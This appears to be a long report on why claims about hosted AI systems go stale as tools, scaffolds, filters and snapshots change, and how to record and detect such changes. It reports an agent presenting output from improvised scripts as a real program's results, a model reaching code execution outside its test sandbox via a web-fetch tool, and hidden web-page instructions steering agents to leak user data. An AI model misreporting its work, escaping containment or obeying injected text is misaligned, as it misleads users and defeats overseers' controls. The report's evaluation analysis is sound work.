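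Developers who use the API can also choose whether blocked Fable requests go to an Opus model. Artificial Analysis had this setting on in its September test, and the fallback models wrote about 4% of the output. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. The lower ranking is the relevant one for a deployer who leaves the setting off.

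The safeguards can also reduce scores on ordinary work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos, which is less restricted. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Scores with and without tools

Tools can change a score far more than effort does. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports several tests that it ran with and without tools. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, hugobowne summarizes a similar comparison for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields.

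| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialist charts) | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Chartography | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD (writing code for 3D parts) | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| BenchCAD | Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| BenchCAD | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Mythos 5.1 | 91.33% | 93.88% |

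In Chartography, the model reads values from charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts. For the runs with tools, Anthropic gave it the image file, an environment for running code and a tool for cropping images. The model could then enlarge part of a chart or analyse it with a program instead of estimating a value from the whole picture. In BenchCAD, the model sees drawings of an industrial part and writes code that reproduces its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

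Tools helped much less in mathematics. Mythos 5.1 tried each of ArXivMath's 49 problems four times, and its scores with and without tools differed by only five of 196 attempts. The model could already solve most of the problems without tools, and code execution would not necessarily help it solve the rest.

Tools can also change how models compare. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are almost equal on BenchCAD without tools, but Opus 5 is far ahead when both models have them. On Chartography, tools shrink Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13 points to about three. A deployer who switches off code execution for security reasons should therefore not rely on a ranking that Anthropic obtained with it on.

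OpenAI published an even larger difference for o3, although in two separate documents. The launch card reported that o3 answered 49% of the questions on SimpleQA, the factual test described earlier, correctly and 51% incorrectly. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that o3 with web browsing answered 95.4% correctly and 4.6% incorrectly. On PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, the rate of made-up answers fell from 33% to 2.4%.

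OpenAI explained that it had measured the launch figures without browsing. But o3 could browse the web from the start, so the launch card understated how well the model could answer factual questions with search enabled. The lower scores still apply to deployers who use o3 without search, and they are a better measure of the model's factual recall.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 in three scaffolds on ProgramBench, a test in which the model receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic used 166 tasks, from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the SQLite database.

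In the simplest scaffold, one agent did all the work. In another, five equal agents worked on separate copies of the code, exchanged messages and shared their results. In the last, a lead agent could start any number of helpers and give each its own instructions.

The team of five took about half as long as the single agent to reach an average score of 0.6, meaning the programs passed 60% of the hidden tests. The lead agent with helpers was slower than the team to reach that score but achieved the highest final score. Both arrangements used more computation to reach a given score quickly. Claims about how long a model takes to do a task, or whether it can meet a deadline, therefore also depend on the scaffold.

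Anthropic calculated the times by applying fixed processing speeds to the amount of text and adding the measured time for running tools, so that busy servers would not distort them. In 72% of the runs, Opus 5 took over at least one turn after a safety classifier intervened, although this affected less than 1% of all turns. Anthropic therefore recommends using the results to compare scaffolds, not as absolute scores.

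A scaffold can also make a model worse, as in the second Claude Code change. The scaffold normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so the model can use its reasons for earlier edits. To make resuming a session cheaper, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the scaffold kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued to work but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

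The error passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where Anthropic's staff might have noticed it. A benchmark that starts a new session for every task would not have found it either.

Scaffolds also complicate comparisons between companies' models. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran its own models in Claude Code and quoted a score for GPT-5.6 Sol that testers had obtained in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic found that the new version of the test reduces the effect of differences between scaffolds, such as how much memory they use and how they shorten long conversations. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex and reported that the two together completed computer tasks 1.9 times as fast. A customer who runs Astra in another scaffold may not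 get the same gain.

### Why "cannot do" claims are the most exposed

A difficult task usually has several steps, and a single weak step can make the whole task fail. Suppose a model completes each of four steps 95% of the time but the fifth only 2% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task in 0.95⁴ × 0.02, or about 1.6%, of attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has a 44% chance of seeing no success, and may reasonably report that the model cannot do the task. If a new tool then raises the fifth step to 90%, the model succeeds in 73% of attempts, even though it is no better at the other four steps.

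Adding tools is more likely to make a "cannot do" claim outdated than a "can do" claim. A "cannot do" claim has to hold for every tool and scaffold that anyone might add, and testers can try only a few. A "can do" claim usually survives new tools because the model can still work the way it did before. It becomes outdated mainly when somebody removes a tool or makes a change that hinders the model.

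*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much such additions improve performance. It measures each gain by the extra training that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with a tool as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the gain is C′/C. The estimated gain was more than 5 for most of the techniques reviewed, and more than 20 for some.

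Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. Asking a model to think step by step required no further training, and on many tests it improved results as much as increasing training computation more than ninefold would have.

These figures are rough and describe models that are now old. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, did no experiments of their own, and had little confidence in any single estimate. A large gain on arithmetic from a calculator is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks. Many of the tool techniques required some additional training, typically at less than 1% of the original training cost. Current models can usually use tools already, so a deployer can often get the benefit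 just by connecting one. To allow for such gains, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability known to be dangerous.

Even a simple tool can give a model abilities that its developer did not expect. While preparing for Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic tested a tool that fetched web pages from any address the model wrote. It found that a model could use the tool to send code it had written to public web services, which would run the code outside the closed test environment and make further requests to the internet. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Before that change, someone reading the list of tools could have wrongly concluded that the model could not run code outside the test environment.

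The best-known case of a new risk classification after tools were added is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched on July 17, 2025. It combined a model from the o3 family with a web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. In April, OpenAI had concluded that o3 did not reach its "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But it treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had done so.

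OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It described the decision as a precaution after a series of small improvements, and considered its earlier models already close to the threshold. The agent also used a new model, so it differed from o3 in more than its tools.

Tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, nevertheless suggest that the tools mattered. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that did not benefit much from searching and combining sources, and better on those that did. SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions from another test, the agent failed just as o3 had. These samples are very small, but the results are consistent with the browser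 supplying a missing step.

The agent seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. At first it worked through long series of searches, reasoning and code, but later it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's. If SecureBio had run only those sets, it could have concluded that the tools added nothing.

After the new classification, OpenAI also had to defend the launch differently. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, OpenAI had previously been able to argue that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities, and the agent was the first case in which it relied on its safeguards instead. EU rules now also list added tools as a reason to reassess a model.

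The same tools made the agent easier to attack. Someone can hide instructions in a web page, for example to make an agent send a user's private data elsewhere. In OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, the agent resisted 67% of them, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing agent based on o3. OpenAI responded partly by limiting the terminal's network access to certain downloads and switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent. It said it might reconsider both restrictions later. Lifting either would call for reassessing the risk of data theft.

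### Tools that other people control

Some tools change without any action by the provider or the deployer. Web search results, for example, depend on what other people have published and how the search company ranks it. After the July 2025 failure, the "MechaHitler" story spread across the web. When users asked xAI's new model, Grok 4, for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the meme. xAI also said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for the opinions of xAI or Elon Musk and aligned its answer with them. A new post by Musk could therefore change the model's answer.

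xAI edited the system prompt to correct both problems. For the second, it added an instruction not to base opinions on its developers' public statements, and announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). Until then, the correction depended on an instruction that a later prompt edit could remove.

Changes on the web can also raise a test score without improving the model. If someone posts a benchmark's answers, a model with web search may find them. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and has another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sites. In the change log of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detection method had found three more cases of cheating. That correction was small, but a list of sites blocked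 at launch will become less complete as new pages with answers appear.

Outsiders can also change tool descriptions, the short texts that a model uses to decide which tool to call. They describe what each tool does and what information it needs. If a deployer connects a tool run by another company, for example through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections, that company usually supplies the description and can rewrite it. The model reads the new text, so the change can affect its behaviour much as a system prompt edit does. A clumsy revision might lead the model to stop using the tool or to send it the wrong information, and a malicious one could contain instructions to leak data. Neither revision would change the deployer's own code or the model's identifier.

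Outside companies can also withdraw something a test needs. DRACO, a test of long research reports, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main grader. That model was no longer available when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. According to the paper that introduced DRACO, a different grader can change scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. Anthropic's scores are therefore not comparable with the originals.

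### What chatbots tell users about their own abilities

Many people find out what a chatbot can do by asking it, but its answer can also be outdated because a model has no direct way to inspect the product around it. It relies on its training data, the system prompt, its tool descriptions and anything it finds by searching. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with training data that ended in June, so that data cannot cover a tool Anthropic added in October. If a deployer connects a search tool but leaves an old line in the system prompt saying the assistant has no internet access, the chatbot may tell users that it cannot look things up.

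The opposite error occurs when a tool is missing or broken. SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with a specialized design program. The agent could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. A user who saw only the agent's answer would have believed it could run the program and might have used the made-up sequences in further work.

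## Tying each claim to the system that was tested

To check an old claim, a reader first has to know which configuration it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any claim about a hosted AI system into two parts: that some configuration behaved in a certain way during a test, and that people who use the system under its public name get that same configuration. The claim is "bound" if a later reader can confirm the second part and "unbound" if not. An unbound claim may well be true, but nobody can tell which system it is true of.

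Readers of a security report on ordinary software can usually confirm which version was tested. The report can include a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so anyone with a copy of the file can check whether it is the one in the report. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so they can identify the model only by the name the provider gives it.

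*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows why an incomplete record can be a problem. In September 2025, and again a year later, Facchini asked the OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in an invented startup. Each round had 5,400 requests with the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university. On average, the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The pattern across all nine effects Facchini measured, including those of gender and origin, changed more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.005).

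The test program had saved every prompt, and the files from the two years were identical, so Facchini could rule out the wording as the cause of the change. But in 2025 the program had not saved the model name that the API returned with each answer, although doing so would have taken almost no effort. By 2026, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so Facchini can't say what caused the difference.

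### The claim record

A claim record lists what someone needs to know to repeat a test and to notice when its result no longer applies. Suppose an online shop builds a customer assistant on a provider's model and writes on its website, "Our AI assistant answers your refund questions accurately." Nobody can check this, because "accurately" could mean 95% or 70%. The sentence also has no version or date, so it could stay on the site for years while the shop replaces the entire system behind the assistant.

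The shop could instead publish a figure and keep a record like this one, in which every entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "In a test in November 2026, our assistant answered 82% of refund questions correctly." |
| Snapshot | examplemodel-2026-08-20; fixed, according to the provider's documentation; the API returned this name with every answer |
| System prompt | Version 14, hash beginning 9f3a71c2 |
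| Tools | Order lookup 3.2; policy search 1.8, with the documents of November 6 |
| Scaffold | The shop's chat software 5.1, at most six tool calls per question |
| Reasoning effort | Low |
| Filters | Provider's default filter on; shop's filter for personal data on |
| Test set | Refund questions, version 3, a random sample from October's customer chats |
| Grader | graderemodel-2026-07-02 with grading prompt version 2, hash beginning 41d08be6 |
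| Date | November 9, 2026 |
| Number of items | 500, each asked once; 410 correct |
| Uncertainty | About plus or minus 3.4 points (95% confidence interval) |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| The claim lapses when | The snapshot, system prompt, tools, scaffold, effort or filters change; the refund policy changes; or February 9, 2027 arrives |

The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a percentage, 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), which gives 0.034, or 3.4 points. It accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for grading mistakes or the possibility that customers ask harder questions after Christmas.

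If an employee rewrites the system prompt in December, the prompt's hash will no longer match the record, and the owner will know to retest the assistant before repeating the figure. The refund policy is on the list because it determines which answers are correct. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an unchanged assistant that still tells customers "30 days" will be wrong.

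A claim has to specify exactly what the test measured. Facchini compared DeepSeek-V3.1 with a successor, V4-Pro, a year later. Among founders who received money, the advantage of an elite university had shrunk from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who tracked only the amounts would have seen what looked like a large improvement and missed the growing gap in funding rates.

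The snapshot entry should include whether the model name can later point to a different snapshot, because even specialists get this wrong. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) treats Anthropic's claude-opus-4-7 as a name that can change in this way because it contains no date. But the name is fixed, like claude-sonnet-4-6, according to the documentation that Abraham and Bucknall cite.

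OpenAI has also provided a more detailed identifier with each answer, a code called system_fingerprint, and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, and the most common one came with only 8.4% of the answers. A record that relied on this code would have gone out of date almost immediately. OpenAI has not published exactly what determines the code, so the variety does not prove that the model behaved differently each time. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

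A capability claim should identify the grader as carefully as the model, because a different grader can change the score by many points, as with DRACO. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for models used as graders, recommends reporting the grader's version, date of access, sampling settings and final prompt. It notes that researchers often identify the grader only as "ChatGPT". *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a tool that automatically stores hashes of the grader's prompts, so that any later edit can be detected.

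People forget to fill in forms, so software should require the record where it can. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that a test run fail automatically if required fields or the scoring program's version are missing, or if the model's version is a movable label such as "main". Keeping the result of every item also helps. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a shared format that links each question and its score to a particular run and model. With such a file, the shop could later see which of the 500 answers had changed, as well as how the total had changed.

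### What evaluation reports leave out

Developers' own reports need similar information. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under these criteria, a report should identify the exact model versions tested and whether any of them is identical to the deployed version. If none is, the developer should estimate how much the tested and deployed versions differ in capability. The report should also list the active safeguards, the tools and scaffold, the number of items and test runs, and the margin of error.

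For "cannot do" claims, STREAM includes the result that would count against the claim, which an ordinary score does not provide. In its hypothetical example, a developer decides before the test that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would call for more testing. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

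The STREAM standard covers only reporting, so a report can meet all its criteria and still describe a bad test or a dangerous model. But a report that meets them gives outsiders enough detail to spot a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate STREAM. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance and stating which findings would refute the conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so the gaps in other reports were probably larger.

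OpenAI tested o3 on questions about problems in virology experiments, using a format with a single correct option. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which had developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking out all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. Still, a reader who remembered only the name of the test and the two 59% scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at these problems.

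Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked for such gaps across public test results. They built a website that combines results from many sources into a single record for each test and shows what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It also identifies exactly what each score measures. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, a particular selection of problems.

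In this collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the few settings that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for repeating a test. For most benchmarks, these are only the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Where developers and outside testers both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' results included none of these settings, while the outside testers' results included 16.6% of them on average. The documentation of the benchmarks themselves contained a median of 10.7% of the desired information.

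These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. Some results come from leaderboards, and the database may be missing settings that developers mention in long PDFs. Some models also have no temperature to report. Facchini found, for example, that Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept one. But a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard faces the same gaps, even if the missing details are published elsewhere.

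Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Without knowing the test settings, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from the test or from a change in the model.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

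Even a perfect description of a test is of limited use if readers can't connect it to the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures whether they can. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that serve other companies' models.

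The Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement of old models and safety tests, plus four for hosts only. One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. When every provider got zero on a question, the team searched again for a counterexample.

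| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to choose a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, partly |
| A way for outsiders to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |
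| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |

OpenAI got the most points, 23 of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. The average was 16.4. The table is more informative than the totals, because a provider can earn many points for change logs and retirement notices without linking its safety scores to any model that customers can call.

Anthropic partly identifies the snapshot it tested. It says it ran the Claude Opus 4.7 evaluations on the final released version, but for some dangerous capabilities, the model's card gives the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those scores are useful as an upper limit, but they do not describe the model that customers get.

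GPT-5 is a clearer example of the gap. OpenAI published a forty-page card with detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API uses other names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not connect the two sets of names. An auditor who wants to repeat a test therefore has to guess which snapshot to call. If the score differs, the model may have changed, or the auditor may have guessed wrong.

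ChatGPT users know even less about which version they are using. Seven of the nine providers run both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Providers could do better, and Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already does so in a commercial service. It identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later confirm that Replicate is serving the same files, though customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version it names. The hash does not cover a system prompt that a deployer adds, but it would have let the auditor answer the question about GPT-5.

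Ristea and Mavroudis discuss reducing the need to trust the provider by running its model in a protected part of a processor, which would sign each answer together with proof of the weights and settings in use. An auditor could verify the signature without seeing the weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that runs a safety test in such an environment and publishes a signed statement linking the model's hash, the test and the result. Large providers would need suitable hardware and a lot of engineering to run models this way for all their customers. The method also fails if the provider controls the whole system that issues the proofs, and outsiders can't use it without the provider's cooperation.

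### Contracts and independent testing

Outsiders who can't match a model to its evaluation could repeat the tests themselves, but the terms of service may not allow it. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, prohibiting use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Cohere also earned the highest share of the Scorecard points available to it, so a provider with good documentation may still restrict outside tests.

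The other five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Their terms restrict the use of their models for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. That reading is broad, because a university that measures refusal rates is not building a competitor, though a rival company running the same test might be. The uncertainty can still discourage a small research group that cannot afford a lawsuit or that depends on its account. Among the hosts, Together AI explicitly bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

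Testing the chatbots that consumers use is harder still. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on chatbots for health questions, names terms of service, request limits and software that blocks bots as obstacles. Researchers can use the API instead, but they may then miss the effects of the chatbot's memory, routing or additional safety filters.

Developers could remove the legal part of this problem without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they publish explicit permission for good-faith testing and promise not to retaliate against researchers who report problems. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

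Facchini read the public contract terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI and found no clause that promises a stable model or notice of changes. The providers promise fixed snapshots only in their documentation, which they can rewrite, and these promises have exceptions. OpenAI, for instance, says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private contracts.

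### Why providers withhold details

Providers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A precise description of a biology test or of a way around a filter could help someone misuse the model. Published test questions can end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. A developer's methods for getting the best performance out of a model may also be commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include its confirmation in the report.

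None of these reasons applies to naming the snapshot, which reveals nothing dangerous. A provider could even publish the hash of a secret system prompt. Outsiders could not read the prompt from the hash, but if the provider kept the hash up to date, they could see when the prompt had changed.

Other reasons are more about cost and convenience. Developers write their reports under pressure to launch, and several teams may contribute to one document. A precise record also helps outsiders show that a claim has lapsed. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their proposal for fixed re-testing triggers because it would raise costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to change models quietly. This guess about motives is plausible, but the Scorecard has no evidence from inside the companies to test it.

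A zero on the Scorecard means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence of a practice. The company may still have internal records of exactly which snapshot each test used. Another rater might have scored some borderline cases differently, and Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study. Documents also can't show whether a provider keeps the promises it makes in them. Checking that requires querying the live systems repeatedly, as a separate audit of 13 providers did.

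## Finding out that a deployed system has changed

The easiest way for a deployer to notice changes is to keep its own change log. Whenever an employee edits the system prompt, connects a tool, selects another effort level or replaces a document in the search store, they record the date, the old and new versions and the reason. Release software can block any change that has no entry. If customers of the online shop start complaining on Tuesday, the shop can see that somebody shortened the prompt on Monday. If the log shows no change, the shop can look for other causes, such as a change by the provider, a change to a tool that another company runs or a new kind of customer question.

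A change log records what people meant to change, which may differ from what the software does. Anthropic could have logged a change to Claude Code as "delete old reasoning once after an idle hour", while the faulty code deleted it on every turn. The deployer's log also omits changes made by the provider.

### Release notes and retirement notices

Providers' release notes fill part of that gap. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish them, but the notes record new models and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. At most four of the providers describe how an existing version's behaviour has changed. Only two offer the notes in a form that software can read, so somebody has to keep checking a web page for the others. Chatbot users get even less information, since only Mistral, of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API, includes chatbot updates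 in its notes for developers.

Deployers learn from retirement notices when a snapshot will become unavailable. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, and that the provider gave less than it promised in both cases that could be checked. A company that tests its system once a year may therefore lose the model before the next test. Only one of the four models in Facchini's September 2025 audit was still available under the same name and access route a year later.

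Retirement dates for the same model can differ between providers, so a deployer has to follow the notices of the company it buys from. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10. Retirement doesn't always cause an error message. Groq automatically sends requests for some old Llama models to newer ones, so a deployer who missed the notice could keep using the old name without realising the model had changed.

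### Pinned snapshots

Pinning means calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. It protects the deployer from the most drastic kind of change, a new model under the same name, but only until the provider retires the snapshot. The provider can still change the filters, routing or serving software. When Ristea and Mavroudis tracked OpenAI's system codes, even the steadiest of the four dated snapshots returned 37 different codes in two months.

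Whether these hidden changes affect results seems to depend on what people measure. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, a 2026 paper, reports tests of the snapshot gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 on 164 programming tasks. The model solved 93% of them in April and May, and a repeat in August gave no strong evidence of a change. Facchini did find a change under the dated name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but that study covered a full year and thousands of investment decisions, which can reveal small shifts in judgement that a pass-or-fail coding test would miss.

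A more dramatic case, described in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), is doubtful. The experiment tested how strongly a grading model influences the AI agents it grades. With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the grader, the effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026 and absent in all eight in June. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". But according to *EPC* (2026), which reports the same result, the requests went through third-party gateways, and nobody had repeated the measurements on OpenAI's own API. A gateway may have switched to another model or altered the requests, and pinning a model version is of little use if the gateway doesn't pass on the right model name.

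### Daily probe questions

A deployer can also ask the system the same questions every day and store the answers. If the questions go through the finished product, they test the prompt, tools and filters as well as the model. This method also works for chatbots that offer no fixed snapshots.

In September 2026, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 in its chat interface every day when its training data ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered the end of August (*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, 2026). Models are unreliable about such facts, so these answers alone would be weak evidence of a change. But on the same six days, Sonnet 5 also wrote comments that were about 16% longer and gave proposed political reforms lower scores, averaging 3.41 instead of 3.67. Anthropic most likely served a different model or configuration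 under the same name on those days. It wasn't the later Sonnet 5.5, which gave June as its cutoff when it appeared in the interface.

A small set of probes misses rare failures. If a shop asks ten questions a day and the failure rate rises from 3% to 8%, it will see a failure about every day or two instead of every three or four days, which is easy to overlook. Probes also can't detect changes in subjects they don't cover. And because most models vary their wording between requests, a different answer doesn't mean that the system changed. To tell whether it did, the shop needs many answers and a statistical test.

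### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test asks whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for endpoints, the addresses at which a particular company serves a particular model. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
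2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own computers, and the same number from the endpoint. That gives 250 answers from each.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and measures how often they match.
4. It calculates the average similarity within the reference answers (R), within the endpoint's answers (E) and between the two groups (B). The test statistic is R + E − 2B.
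5. The program mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

If the same model produced both groups, an answer should resemble the other group's answers as much as its own group's, so the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose instead that R is 0.20, E is 0.26 and B is 0.18. The statistic is then 0.20 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.10. The random splits show whether chance alone often produces a value that large.

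The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues altered models by lowering their numerical precision or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes a model's text recognisable. With ten answers per prompt, the median power across these models was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions, but it almost always detected when one model had replaced another from a different family.

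In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published. Because hosts might use either 16-bit or 32-bit precision, an endpoint was flagged only if it differed from the published weights at both. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and say that no tested company saw the results before publication.

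Each test cost less than a dollar, but the tester needs reference answers to compare against. Outsiders can generate these for Llama by running the model, because Meta publishes its weights. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference may be answers that somebody collected earlier from the same endpoint. A deployer that wants to be able to run such a test should save several hundred answers when it first tests a system, because it can't collect them after the model has changed.

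### Tracking token probabilities

Cost matters more when tests run every hour. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that needs the model to produce only one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

Some APIs return not only the token but also the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records these numbers. They fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the server handles other customers' requests at the same time. So the tester repeats the request, averages the values for each candidate and calculates how far the averages have moved between two periods. To check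 whether the movement is larger than chance would explain, the tester compares it with the differences between random splits of the pooled results, as in Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on small, deliberate changes to five open models. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

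| Method | What it compares | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Correct answers | $332 | 0.878 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of longer answers | $146 | 0.670 |
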